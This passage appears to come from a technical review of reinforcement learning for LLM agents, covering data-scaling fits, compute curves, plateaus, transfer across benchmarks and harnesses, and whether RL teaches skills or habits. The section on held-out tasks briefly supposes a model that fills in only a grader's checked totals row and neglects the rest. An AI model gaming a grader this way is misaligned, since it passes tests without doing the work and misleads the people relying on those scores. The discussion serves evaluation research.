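He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured what different kinds of extra data are worth. They varied the number of environments, the number of tasks, and the number of attempts per task separately, each over a 32-fold range, and fitted the curve

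$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty, \qquad L = -\log p.$$

Here $p$ is the success rate on held-out tasks and $D$ is the amount of one kind of data. $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data of that kind, $K$ sets the scale, and $\alpha$ measures how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks. For Qwen3-8B solving maths problems with a Python tool, $\alpha$ was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts.

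Doubling the number of environments would remove 25% of the reducible loss, compared with 16% for doubling the tasks and 7% for doubling the attempts. For a model that succeeds 40% of the time and has a ceiling of 60%, doubling the environments would raise the success rate to about 44.2%, doubling the tasks to 42.8%, and doubling the attempts to 41.2%. Halving the reducible loss would take about 5 times as many environments, 14 times as many tasks, or more than 500 times as many attempts. Environments had the largest effect and attempts the smallest in all 21 tested combinations of model, algorithm and field. The fields included software, web browsing and app use.

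The study counts an environment as new if its tools, stored data, rules or grader interface differ, even when the underlying repository or app is the same. New repositories and apps mattered most. In software, He and colleagues compared 64 variants of one repository with eight variants of each of eight repositories, using the same compute. The eight-repository set raised success on unseen repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%. Changing only the content, such as the starting state, had almost no effect.

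A generated environment cost about $4.10 and a generated task about 18 cents. He and colleagues calculate that new repositories or apps give the most improvement per dollar up to a cost of roughly $40 each. They expect a real repository with a working harness and grader to cost more than that, in which case adding tasks to existing environments may be a better use of the money.

He and colleagues found little value in extra attempts when they measured an average over a large pool. Pu and colleagues did well on AppWorld with larger groups, but they enlarged the groups for the hardest tasks, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

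A study at Apple reached a similar conclusion about variety using demonstrations alone. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, generated 458,752 tasks in 64 artificial apps and fine-tuned 849 models on different subsets. They considered RL too expensive to repeat that many times. Their formula for the score is

$$\hat P = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A\,S\,D)\big)\;\sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu},$$

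where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, and the other lower-case letters are constants fitted to the data. $A$ is the number of apps, $S$ the number of starting databases for each task, $D$ the amount of distracting data in each database, and $T$ the number of tasks per app. The first factor is a ceiling, which rises with variety and complexity. The second shows how close to that ceiling the model gets as the number of tasks per app grows.

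With up to 512 tasks in total, spreading them over only eight apps worked best. With 4,096 or more, 64 apps were clearly best, and models trained on eight apps had levelled off much lower. The formula also predicted the scores of runs with up to 16 times as much training compute as any used to fit it. On a scale where 0 is the untrained model and 1 is the best result of any trained model, its average error was 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a formula based only on the number of tasks. Szot and colleagues caution that they tested the formula on data from a single pipeline, so it may not carry over to others.

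### Training steps and the shape of the curve

The best evidence on how accuracy responds to RL compute comes from single-answer problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on maths. They found that the pass rate $R_C$ after an amount of compute $C$ follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

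$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which a run has made half its possible gain. $B$ sets how steep the rise is. With $B = 1$, a run makes three quarters of its possible gain by three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 90% by nine times. Late in a run, each further point takes far more compute than the points before it.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the rest of the run, up to 100,000 GPU-hours. GSPO levelled off well above DAPO, and calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The order of the training problems and the way of normalizing advantages mostly changed how fast the model reached its ceiling. If agents behave the same way, the small advantage of easy-first training might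 disappear in a longer run. Model size had a larger effect. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a larger mixture-of-experts model in the same study matched the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute.

No result for agentic tasks is as strong. Szot and colleagues tested their curve by extrapolation, but they trained on demonstrations. In an RL study, He and colleagues fitted formulas to small runs on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, then predicted that a 14-billion-parameter model would score 51.7% with four times as much compute as the largest of those runs. It scored 51.3%. But the test used maths problems with a Python tool, which are much shorter than repository work, and the formulas predict accuracy from the amount of data rather than the length of a run.

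A single before-and-after result gives very little information about the curve. DeepSWE-Preview's rise from 23% to 42% fits a ceiling of 45% as well as one of 80%. With $B = 1$, doubling the compute would bring it to about 43% in the first case and 52% in the second. Distinguishing these cases requires accurate scores throughout training. Khatri and colleagues tested their models every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. One such test on repository tasks would take 16,000 attempts, about a sixth of the number in DeepSWE-Preview's training run. The number of attempts needed probably explains much of the gap in the evidence.

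### Where agentic runs have levelled off

Agents' reported plateaus on SWE-bench Verified vary widely. The first RL stage of the Nebius run levelled off at about 36%. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) generates new tasks aimed at gaps in the agent's skills. An earlier self-play method levelled off at 48.0%, while the *Socratic-SWE* model scored 50.4% after three rounds and 52.0% after five. The paper attributes its model's plateau to a fixed pool of repositories, which yielded fewer and fewer tasks that taught the model anything new. This is plausible given how much new repositories mattered in He and colleagues' results, but the paper did not test a larger pool.

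A fixed set of tasks can also run out of informative ones. *SENTINEL* (2026) generates new tasks because methods that select the most informative tasks from a pool can't help once those run out. A developer can check for this by counting the groups of attempts that all have the same result. According to *What Broke & Why*, groups that become uniform early are the sign of a collapsed run, whereas in a saturated run the results still differ but their average stops rising.

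Some plateaus come from the training method. When Zhang and colleagues let the current model and an older version of it take turns choosing actions within an attempt, their 14-billion-parameter model reached 67.7% on the knowledge-graph tasks. Without this mixing, it peaked earlier and scored 55.7%. That 12-point difference is larger than the gains from most changes to the data in the studies above. A model whose accuracy has stopped rising may therefore not have reached its limit.

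The ceiling for the strongest models is unknown. He and colleagues did not test models larger than 14 billion parameters, and the Apple study stopped at 27 billion. Rufus-Air's small gains in coding suggest that a few thousand public tasks add little to a model that already solves two thirds of SWE-bench Verified. But the trillion-parameter model that Mehta, Ritchie and Chen trained gained 12 points on the harder DeepSWE benchmark, from far fewer attempts than DeepSWE-Preview needed. It started lower, at 31%, so it had more room to improve. Accuracy on an old benchmark can level off while the same kind of training still improves a model on harder tasks.

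## Testing whether the gains carry over to other tasks, tools and fields

All the runs in the previous section tested a model on tasks like those it had trained on. Companies that train an agent usually want it for other work, in their own repositories, with their own tools, and perhaps in a field that the training data left out. Researchers call improvement outside the training data "transfer", and their results conflict. After RL on 1,700 coding tasks, one model improved on all six outside benchmarks its developers tried. In another study, RL in one environment lowered the model's scores elsewhere in 16 of 18 tests.

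### Why held-out tasks are a weak test

The mildest test of transfer uses new tasks of the same kind as those in training, usually ones the developers held back. A new benchmark also changes who wrote the tasks and graders, and a new harness changes how the agent has to work. Tasks much longer than any in training, and tasks from a different field, are even further from the training conditions. Tests often change two or three of these things at once.

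Held-out tasks are the weakest evidence that gains carry over, because they share so much with the training tasks. Suppose every task in a collection asks for a spreadsheet, and the grader checks only the row of totals. A model that learns to fill in that row and neglect the rest will do well on the held-out tasks too. Held-out tasks can still expose a failure, since a model that improves only on the training tasks has probably memorized them.

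Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI split 403 office-work tasks into 363 for training and 40 for testing. The model's score on the 40 held-out tasks rose by 17.5 points, from 10.0% to 27.5%. Its scores on five outside benchmarks rose by 2.8 to 9.6 points. The researchers treat the held-out score only as a check that their training pipeline works.

### Six coding benchmarks

Surge AI sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a small set of expert-written tasks has broad effects. In the company's coding study, Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,000 change requests to real repositories and 700 command-line jobs, all written by experts. Each instruction lists separate requirements that hidden checks can test. The model went through the set about once.

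Several precautions limit the effect of the company's interest in the results. The team chose in advance which checkpoint to test, didn't tune settings on any benchmark, and reported every benchmark it ran. It found no overlap between its tasks and the benchmarks. Four of the six benchmarks came out after Surge had collected its tasks, although two of these, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4, continue a series whose style was already known.

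| Benchmark | Harness | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | As in training | 439 of 731 (60.1%) | 474 of 731 (64.8%) | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | As in training | 35 of 113 (31.0%) | 49 of 113 (43.4%) | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2 | 60 of 89 (67.4%) | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | As in training | 1 of 74 (1.4%) | 8 of 66 (12.1%) | 2.5 to 20.8 |
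| Terminal-Bench 4 | As in training | 0 of 66 (0.0%) | 5 of 66 (7.6%) | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | Claude Code | 1 of 20 (5.0%) | 5 of 20 (25.0%) | −3.2 to 42.3 |

"As in training" refers to mini-SWE-agent, whose shell-only loop the training harness copied. The team excluded eight of the trained model's Terminal-Bench 3 runs because the harness caused them to fail. Counting those runs as failures lowers the model's score from 12.1% to 10.8%.

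The smallest gain is on SWE-Bench Pro, which has the same format and harness as the repository tasks. Training removed about 12% of the model's failures there and 45% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the harness was new, so the gains do not shrink steadily with distance from the training data.

### Whether the coding gains could be chance

If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ tasks before training and $q$ after it, the standard error of the gain is about

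$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}{n}}.$$

For DeepSWE, $p = 35/113$ and $q = 49/113$, which gives a standard error of 6.4 points. The gain of 12.4 points is 1.94 standard errors, just under the usual threshold of about two.

The figure of 35 comes from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Surge also ran the untrained model with the same software and settings as the trained one, and it solved 30 tasks. The gain over that baseline is 16.8 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. Surge's own run is the fairer comparison, but the public score gives a more cautious estimate of the gain.

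The choice of baseline matters more for Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Surge used a public score for the untrained model instead of running it. If Surge's own run had scored 4.5 points above the public score, the reverse of what happened on DeepSWE, the gain would be about 10 points instead of 14.6.

SWE-Marathon is the only test of much longer work, and nothing in the training set was comparable. The trained model solved five of the 20 tasks and the untrained model solved one. If training had made no difference, a split of the six passes at least as uneven as this, in either direction, would occur 18% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). Mehta and colleagues use Boschloo's test, which is less conservative with small samples, and get a p-value of 0.089, but neither result is strong evidence that training helped. One of the 20 tasks needed a GPU that Surge did not have, so it counted as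 a failure for both models.

Testing on six benchmarks also gives six chances of a lucky result. Under the simplest correction for this, each p-value must be below about 0.008, and none of the gains in the table meets that threshold. A pooled test is more informative. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so the team counted only the newer version, leaving five separate sets of tasks. For each set, the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test compares the trained model's passes with the number expected if training had no effect, which is half of the two models' combined passes.

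The trained model exceeded that number by 17.5 tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, 7 on DeepSWE, 6.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 2.5 on Terminal-Bench 4 and 2 on SWE-Marathon. The total excess is 35.5 tasks, with a standard error of 10.5 and a p-value of 0.0007. The pooled gain is 7.0 points, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 11.0. The p-value is 0.004 on the three benchmarks that came out after the data collection, and 0.02 without the two benchmarks that have public baselines.

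The improvement is therefore very unlikely to come from luck in which tasks the model passed. But SWE-Bench Pro supplies 731 of the 1,019 tasks, so the pooled gain of 7.0 points mostly reflects the benchmark most similar to the training tasks. The test also can't account for chance variation between training runs, because Surge trained the model only once. Surge also didn't train a second model on, say, 1,700 automatically generated tasks, so the study can't show that the expert-written tasks were better than cheaper ones.

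Benchmark size limits most studies of transfer. At pass rates near 40%, a benchmark needs about 770 tasks for a five-point gain to reach two standard errors. Of the six benchmarks here, only SWE-Bench Pro has close to that many.

### New harnesses

Two of Surge's benchmarks used harnesses that the model had never trained in, and it improved on both. Without scores for the same benchmarks in a familiar harness, the results don't show how much of the gain, if any, was lost by switching harnesses.

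Feng and colleagues provide similar evidence. They trained Qwen3.5-27B with their ARISE method in the Kilo Code harness and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in a different harness, Terminus 2. Its average score over three runs rose from 41.6% to 50.6%. Three other training methods applied to the same starting model reached between 43.8% and 46.1%.

A better experiment trains one copy of a model in each of two harnesses, then tests each copy in both harnesses. Li, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *ProgAgent* with two ways of calling tools. In direct calling, the model requests tools turn by turn, and every result goes into its history in full. In programmatic calling, the model writes Python code that calls the tools, keeps the results in variables and prints only what the model needs.

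One study trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on 215 tasks, each in four versions with progressively more data to search through. Models trained to call tools by writing programs scored higher than models trained to call them directly, both when tested with programs and when tested with direct calls, which they had not trained on. Before training, the same Qwen3 models had gained little from writing programs and often scored worse than with direct calls.

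But the tasks suited programs better than direct tool calls. Li and colleagues designed them around loops and combinations of data sources, and kept only those that DeepSeek V4 Pro could sometimes solve by writing programs. With the largest amount of data, that model solved over 90% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts when it wrote programs, and 42% when it called tools directly. A weaker model trained with direct calls would probably have had few successes to learn from. The result may therefore reflect how often each model succeeded in training more than what it learned from using its interface.

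Other gains have depended partly on the harness, including those of the Kaggle agent MLExpert and the model fine-tuned on SWE-smith demonstrations. Together, these results suggest that most of a gain remains when the harness changes, but a developer who knows which harness the agent will use should train in it.

### From office work to software

The office-task study tests a new field. Mehta and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a mixture-of-experts model with 122 billion parameters, on 3,000 successful trajectories from Kimi K2.6, then ran RL on the same 363 tasks. The tasks covered 27 categories, including command-line work but not software engineering.

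| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out office tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 |
| τ²-Bench, simulated customer service | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4, function calling | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 |

The study includes no significance tests. By the formula above, the gain on SWE-Bench Pro is about 42 tasks, or 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is only two or three tasks.

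Toolathlon is closer to the training data than the other benchmarks are, because Surge modeled its collection on Toolathlon, reused some of its tool servers, and consulted its leaderboard when choosing the starting model and the teacher. On BFCL-V4, scores on the agentic and multi-turn parts each rose by about five points, while scores on two other parts fell slightly, so the improvement was mostly in work that takes several steps.

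The cause of the software gain is uncertain. Kimi K2.6 is a much stronger model than the one in training, and its demonstrations may have taught general ways of working that RL alone would not have. The effort floor in the reward may also have contributed. Surge did not train a version without the demonstrations.

An earlier result also weakens the case for transfer from office work to software. When Froger and colleagues trained a model on personal-assistant tasks, its fresh-session score on SWE-Bench Pro changed by no more than the margins of error. But that model started with a much higher score than Surge's and may already have had whatever habits the office tasks taught.

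When the model trained for a second and third pass on the same office tasks, its training reward fell, its outputs became less varied and its performance declined. Mehta and colleagues suggest that more varied tasks would help more than extra passes.

### Training in one environment and testing in others

Studies with smaller models and simpler environments report less favourable results. Xi and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each on a single environment, then tested each copy on all five. Each row of the table shows one model's results.

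| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

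The scores in bold, where the training and test environments match, rose by an average of 41 points. Fifteen of the other 20 scores improved, and the average gain across all 20 was 3.4 points. Much of that gain comes from the grid world BabyAI, where every kind of training raised the score. Without the BabyAI tests, the average falls to 1.7 points.

The largest loss is on WebShop, where the score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training on BabyAI. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI listing the valid actions at every step, which the agent learns to rely on but does not get elsewhere. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same training raised their 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

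Liu and colleagues at Meta found that training in one environment usually lowered scores in others. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in four environments, one at a time, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. They used the two starting points compared in an earlier section, with and without demonstrations. Scores in the training environment rose by 20 to 61 points. Scores in other environments fell in 16 of 18 cases, and the average change across all 18 was a drop of six points. For example, after RL on ALFWorld, the model without demonstrations fell from 34.4% to 15.2% on WebShop.

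In AgentRL, Zhang and colleagues also trained five copies of Qwen2.5-14B, each on one environment, to compare them with the single model trained on all five.

| Trained on | ALFWorld | Databases | Knowledge graphs | Operating system | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 | 48.4 | 35.3 | 26.0 | 17.6 |
| ALFWorld | **89.7** | 49.7 | 22.3 | 33.7 | 15.9 |
| Databases | 0.2 | **73.9** | 26.2 | 43.1 | 16.0 |
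| Knowledge graphs | 4.6 | 57.6 | **72.2** | 40.3 | 19.5 |
| Operating system | 5.7 | 58.2 | 25.3 | **39.8** | 22.0 |
| WebShop | 0.0 | 57.9 | 30.7 | 40.1 | **60.3** |
| All five | **91.5** | **72.2** | **72.8** | **43.6** | **58.5** |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the specialists generalize poorly, but compared with the untrained model, ten of their 20 scores on tasks outside their training rose and ten fell. Every specialist got worse at ALFWorld and knowledge-graph tasks if it had not trained on them, and all got better at database and operating-system tasks.

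Three models that had never trained on the operating-system tasks did about as well on them as the specialist. Most of the gain on those tasks therefore came from something models learn in all five environments, perhaps how to write valid tool calls.

### What helped

**Mixing environments.** Zhang and colleagues' single model averaged 67.7% over the five environments, compared with 67.8% for the best specialist in each. Mixed training thus widened coverage and avoided the specialists' losses, but the gain beyond the five environments was small. On BFCL-v3, an earlier version of the function-calling benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter version rose from 59.9 to 61.4, with the largest gain on multi-turn tasks (16.2 to 19.2).

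Xi and colleagues found that training on environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them. A model trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.5% on TextCraft, slightly more than one trained on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score barely changed, from 86.5% to 86.3%. Scores changed more on environments the model had not trained on. A model trained only on TextCraft scored 38.3% on WebShop, and further training on BabyAI cut that to 23.0%.

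**Richer observations.** Liu and colleagues ranked their four environments by how well training in each preserved scores in the others. SciWorld and Sokoban ranked highest and ALFWorld lowest. The top two had long observations and required long plans, whereas ALFWorld's observations were about half as long. Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, so the researchers tested whether richer observations help by adding irrelevant text to the observations in half of the training attempts. In ALFWorld, for example, the agent might read that a monitor in the room shows a shopping page.

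For the model without demonstrations, adding the text raised the WebShop score after ALFWorld training from 15.2% to 23.8%, and the ALFWorld score after WebShop training from 10.8% to 17.8%. Both scores remained well below their levels before RL, and scores on Sokoban fell by two or three points. The added text mostly reduced the losses, and it is very easy to try.

**Explicit reasoning.** The same team repeated its experiments with a model that gave its actions without first writing out its reasoning. This model sometimes scored higher in the training environment, but reasoning gave the higher score in 13 of 17 comparisons outside it. Three of the four exceptions were on Sokoban, where scores were low either way. After training on ALFWorld, the version with demonstrations scored 30.5% on WebShop with reasoning and 1.0% without it.

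### Why the studies disagree

The averages differ less than the conclusions do.

| Study | Parameters | Training tasks | Average gain in training environment | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and colleagues, coding | 1 trillion | 1,700 repository and terminal tasks | Not reported | +7.0 |
| Mehta and colleagues, office | 122 billion | 363 tasks in 27 categories | +17.5 | +5.4 |
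| Xi and colleagues | 7 billion | One environment at a time | +41 | +3.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, specialists | 14 billion | One environment at a time | +40 | +1.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 billion | One environment at a time | +36 | −6.1 |

These averages cover different benchmarks, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, no study has more than modest gains beyond the training tasks, and only Meta's has a clear average loss.

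The two largest models transferred best, possibly because of their size, but they also trained on the longest and most varied tasks. The only direct comparison of model sizes covers a narrow range. Xi and colleagues ran the same experiments on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the average gains outside the training tasks were 3.3 and 3.4 points.

In the small studies, the realism of the training task explains little about how well gains carry over. Sokoban is an abstract box-pushing puzzle, yet Liu and colleagues' model did better on SciWorld, a science laboratory environment, after training on Sokoban (13.0%) than after training on ALFWorld (10.0%), which resembles SciWorld far more. Surge's tasks are realistic, but neither of its studies compares them with artificial ones.

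The distance between tasks can't be the whole explanation either. Two of the studies trained models of similar size on ALFWorld and tested them on WebShop, with opposite results. The score of Xi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model rose from 28.6 to 34.3, while the score of Meta's 8-billion-parameter model fell from 34.4 to 15.2. Distance should also have the same effect in both directions, but training on SearchQA added 18.5 points on WebShop, while training on WebShop added only 2.1 on SearchQA.

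Meta's model had learned WebShop in a short RL run just beforehand, and a skill learned so recently may be easy to lose. Xi and colleagues trained their model on each environment until it stopped improving before moving on to the next, and it mostly kept its skills. But losing a recently learned skill would not explain why Meta's model also got worse at ALFWorld, which it had not trained on. The two teams also used different model families, Llama and Qwen, which may matter.

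Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, offer another account of the distance between fields. They broke down one successful office trajectory and found 53 subtasks nested up to ten levels deep. They argue that office work and software both require an agent to divide up a goal, combine evidence from many places and satisfy conflicting constraints. On this view, the two fields are closer to each other than their subjects suggest, and closer than two short text games are to each other. They describe the causal link between this shared structure and the gains as a hypothesis, and their experiment did not vary the structure of the tasks.

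Varied training data seems the most likely single explanation. An agent that trains in one environment can earn reward through shortcuts that work only there, such as using BabyAI's list of valid actions. In a collection with 27 categories of office work, a shortcut tied to one tool earns reward on only a few tasks. This explanation fits He and colleagues' finding that new repositories help more than new variants of the same one. AgentRL's small gain on BFCL-v3 counts against it, though five environments may not provide enough variety. To separate the effect of variety from that of model size, researchers would have to train small and large models on both narrow and varied collections with the same number of tasks, then test them on the same outside benchmarks.

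## What the model learns: skills, working habits or benchmark conventions

When training raises a model's score, there are at least four possible explanations. The model may have gained a new skill, such as using a debugger. It may have better working habits, such as rereading the instruction before it submits, without writing better individual commands. It may have got used to the format of one harness or benchmark. Or it may more reliably solve tasks it used to solve only occasionally. Each of these would lead to different results when the test changes.

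| What training mainly changed | Many attempts at each task | New harness or tools | New field | A single step from the same point in a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Solves tasks the untrained model never solves | Gain remains | Gain only where the skill applies | Better |
| Habits | Solves tasks the untrained model almost never solves | Most of the gain remains | Gain remains | Little different |
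| Familiarity with a format | Untrained model catches up | Gain shrinks or vanishes | Gain remains if the format does | Better only at writing valid commands |
| Reliability | Untrained model catches up | Gain remains | Unclear | Better on average |

### Whether training only makes success more reliable

The best-known evidence that models learn reliability comes from problems with a single answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on maths, programming and visual problems. The models trained with RL scored higher with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the models without RL caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter model without RL led its RL-trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

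Both results can be true. Suppose a model solves one task on 30% of attempts and another on 2%, and training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 averaged over the two tasks rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@128 falls from 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues also found that the untrained model could solve nearly all the problems the trained model could. Of the 25 hardest school-maths problems the untrained model solved, 24 had at least one answer with valid reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain its successes. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions instead raised accuracy however many attempts the model was given. On these problems, then, RL mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do, while demonstrations added ability.

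This may not carry over to agents, because on long tasks, making an existing ability more reliable can look the same as gaining a new one. If a task needs 20 correct choices in a row and the model makes each one half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If training raises the chance of each correct choice to 90%, the model succeeds 12% of the time. The trained model does nothing the untrained model couldn't do, but the untrained model could not catch up in any realistic number of attempts.

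Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, repeated the comparison on four interactive benchmarks. The trained models stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. The researchers then varied the number of turns an agent could take. The table shows pass@8 for Qwen3-4B, with GRPO as the training algorithm.

| Benchmark | Untrained, full turn limit | Trained, full limit | Untrained, a quarter of the limit | Trained, a quarter of the limit |
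|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, a grid puzzle (70 turns) | 61.6 | 72.4 | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| DeepCoder-MT, programming (10) | 48.3 | 59.0 | 34.0 | 29.2 |
| BFCL-v3, function calling (24) | 26.4 | 30.2 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| InterCode-SQL, database queries (10) | 33.5 | 46.0 | 23.1 | 23.1 |

Eight attempts are too few to rule out a crossing as late as the ones on maths problems. The right-hand columns are more informative. The trained model did not lead when turns were scarce, though it should have led there too if training had made every step more reliable.

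### Single steps and recovery from errors

To compare individual steps, Zhu and colleagues collected intermediate states from both models' attempts and had each model propose 16 actions from every state. They scored FrozenLake moves by their exact value, which they could calculate, and programming actions by the share of unit tests that the code passed. The trained model's actions were better than the other model's in only 42.8% of FrozenLake states and 46.8% of programming states.

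Next they inserted a wrong action just before each state. From there the trained model chose better in 65.7% and 67.3% of cases. When both models continued from the same errors to the end, the trained one succeeded 51.3% of the time on FrozenLake and 38.5% of the time on the programming tasks, compared with 38.6% and 22.9% for the other model.

This is the most direct evidence that RL can improve how an agent works without improving its individual steps. But it comes from a 4-billion-parameter model on two tasks, and the programming score undervalues steps that only gather information. The FrozenLake score doesn't have that flaw, and it supports the same conclusion.

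The weakness with few turns also seems to be learned. When Zhu and colleagues drew a different turn limit for each group of attempts and told the model what it was, scores at a quarter of the full limit were 5.8 to 8.9 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, and scores at the full limit did not fall. An agent that always has turns to spare in training can recover from a careless first move. But not every model comes to depend on spare turns. The model in Surge AI's coding study improved while its median attempt on the DeepSWE benchmark fell from 150 steps to 98.

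### The compositional hypothesis

The RIVER study (Yao and colleagues) gives the most developed version of the habit account, which it calls agentic compositional generalization. It defines a skill as the ability to carry out one turn correctly, such as writing a valid search command. A habit, which it calls a behavior, is a pattern across turns, such as inspecting files before editing them or dropping an approach that keeps failing. The study proposes that pretraining and demonstrations supply the skills, and that RL shapes the habits that select and combine them. If so, RL in a few fields should help in others, provided the model already has the skills those fields need.

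To check whether RL adds skills, researchers had GPT-5.4 mark which of 60 command-line skills appeared in the model's attempts at 589 test tasks, before and after RL. Skills that were rare before RL stayed rare. Skills that had tended to occur together still did, with a correlation of 0.83 between the co-occurrence patterns before and after RL. The mix of skills the model used on a given task changed much more, with a correlation of 0.27.

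The second figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. An agent rarely works through a task the same way twice, so two runs of the same unchanged model would also differ. Comparisons between tasks are also noisier than comparisons between skills, because each rests on 60 yes-or-no labels rather than 589. The experiment is better evidence that the set of skills barely changed than that RL reorganized them.

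They then asked whether skills or habits better predict success. One statistical model received the skills that appeared in an attempt and the task's category. Another received the 12 behavioral features from the reward experiments, extracted by fixed rules from the commands and their output. Each model scored every attempt. The measure was again the AUC, the share of pairs of one successful and one failed attempt in which the successful one scores higher. For example, if two successful attempts score 0.8 and 0.4 and two failed ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the successful attempt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

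The AUC for habits rose from 0.64 before RL to 0.74 after it, while the AUC for skills stayed at about 0.55.

The gap is probably real, but the comparison favours habits in several ways. The skill labels record that an agent ran a test suite, but not whether it ran the right tests or understood the result. The skill model also had at least 60 weights to fit to perhaps a hundred successes, so it could easily overfit. Some features of conduct also overlap with the outcome. One marks attempts that ended on an error without the agent declaring the task done, and such attempts rarely pass.

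A habit that predicts success also doesn't necessarily cause it, as the failed bonus for checking work showed. Conversely, a habit can matter even when the feature meant to measure it predicts success poorly. Recovery from errors was the trained model's main advantage in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, yet the RIVER feature for it had an AUC of only 0.531. That feature records whether the agent's next command after an error was substantially different, and a different command can be just as wrong.

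### Training on two categories out of eight

The category experiment is better evidence because it changes the training instead of correlating features. As reported earlier, Yao and colleagues trained on only about 800 Debug and Systems tasks and got most of the overall gain that RL on all eight categories produced. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks solved in each category.

| Category | Before RL | RL on Debug and Systems only | RL on all eight |
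|---|---|---|---|
| Debug | 43.5 | 52.2 | 54.3 |
| Systems | 26.2 | 46.4 | 52.4 |
| Data | 29.2 | 47.7 | 56.9 |
| Numerical | 45.5 | 57.6 | 69.7 |
| Graph | 28.1 | 53.1 | 68.8 |
| Security | 21.9 | 46.9 | 40.6 |
| Build | 34.4 | 45.9 | 42.6 |
| Text | 44.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 |

The six categories missing from the narrow training gained 17.2 points on average, and the two included in it gained 14.5. The gain in any single category is weak evidence because it can come from only a few tasks. Judging by the rounded percentages, there are 33 Numerical tasks, so the 12-point gain there is four tasks. But the six categories together rose from about 75 solved tasks to 115 out of 232, far more than chance would produce.

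This is strong evidence that RL did not mainly teach knowledge of each field, since 800 tasks on debugging and systems work contain little about numerical methods. Some field knowledge may still matter, because training on all eight categories added another 9 points on Data and 12 on Numerical. But that run also had more than four times as many tasks, which could explain the extra gains.

All eight categories share a task generator, harness and style of grader, so the experiment can't separate working habits from benchmark conventions. A model that had learned only the conventions of this generator's tasks would also have improved in every category.

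### What changed in paired attempts

Surge AI's researchers compared what their models did on the same task before and after training. In the coding study, Mehta and colleagues first examined the 83 DeepSWE tasks that the untrained Kimi K2.7 Code failed. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, and 84% of the failed attempts broke no existing behaviour. A model that gets this close already has most of the knowledge it needs.

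They then read pairs of attempts, concentrating on tasks that only the trained model solved, and sorted the untrained model's mistakes into four types:

- It lost a requirement. In one task with 20 requirements, it wrote two functions correctly but attached them to the wrong part of the program.
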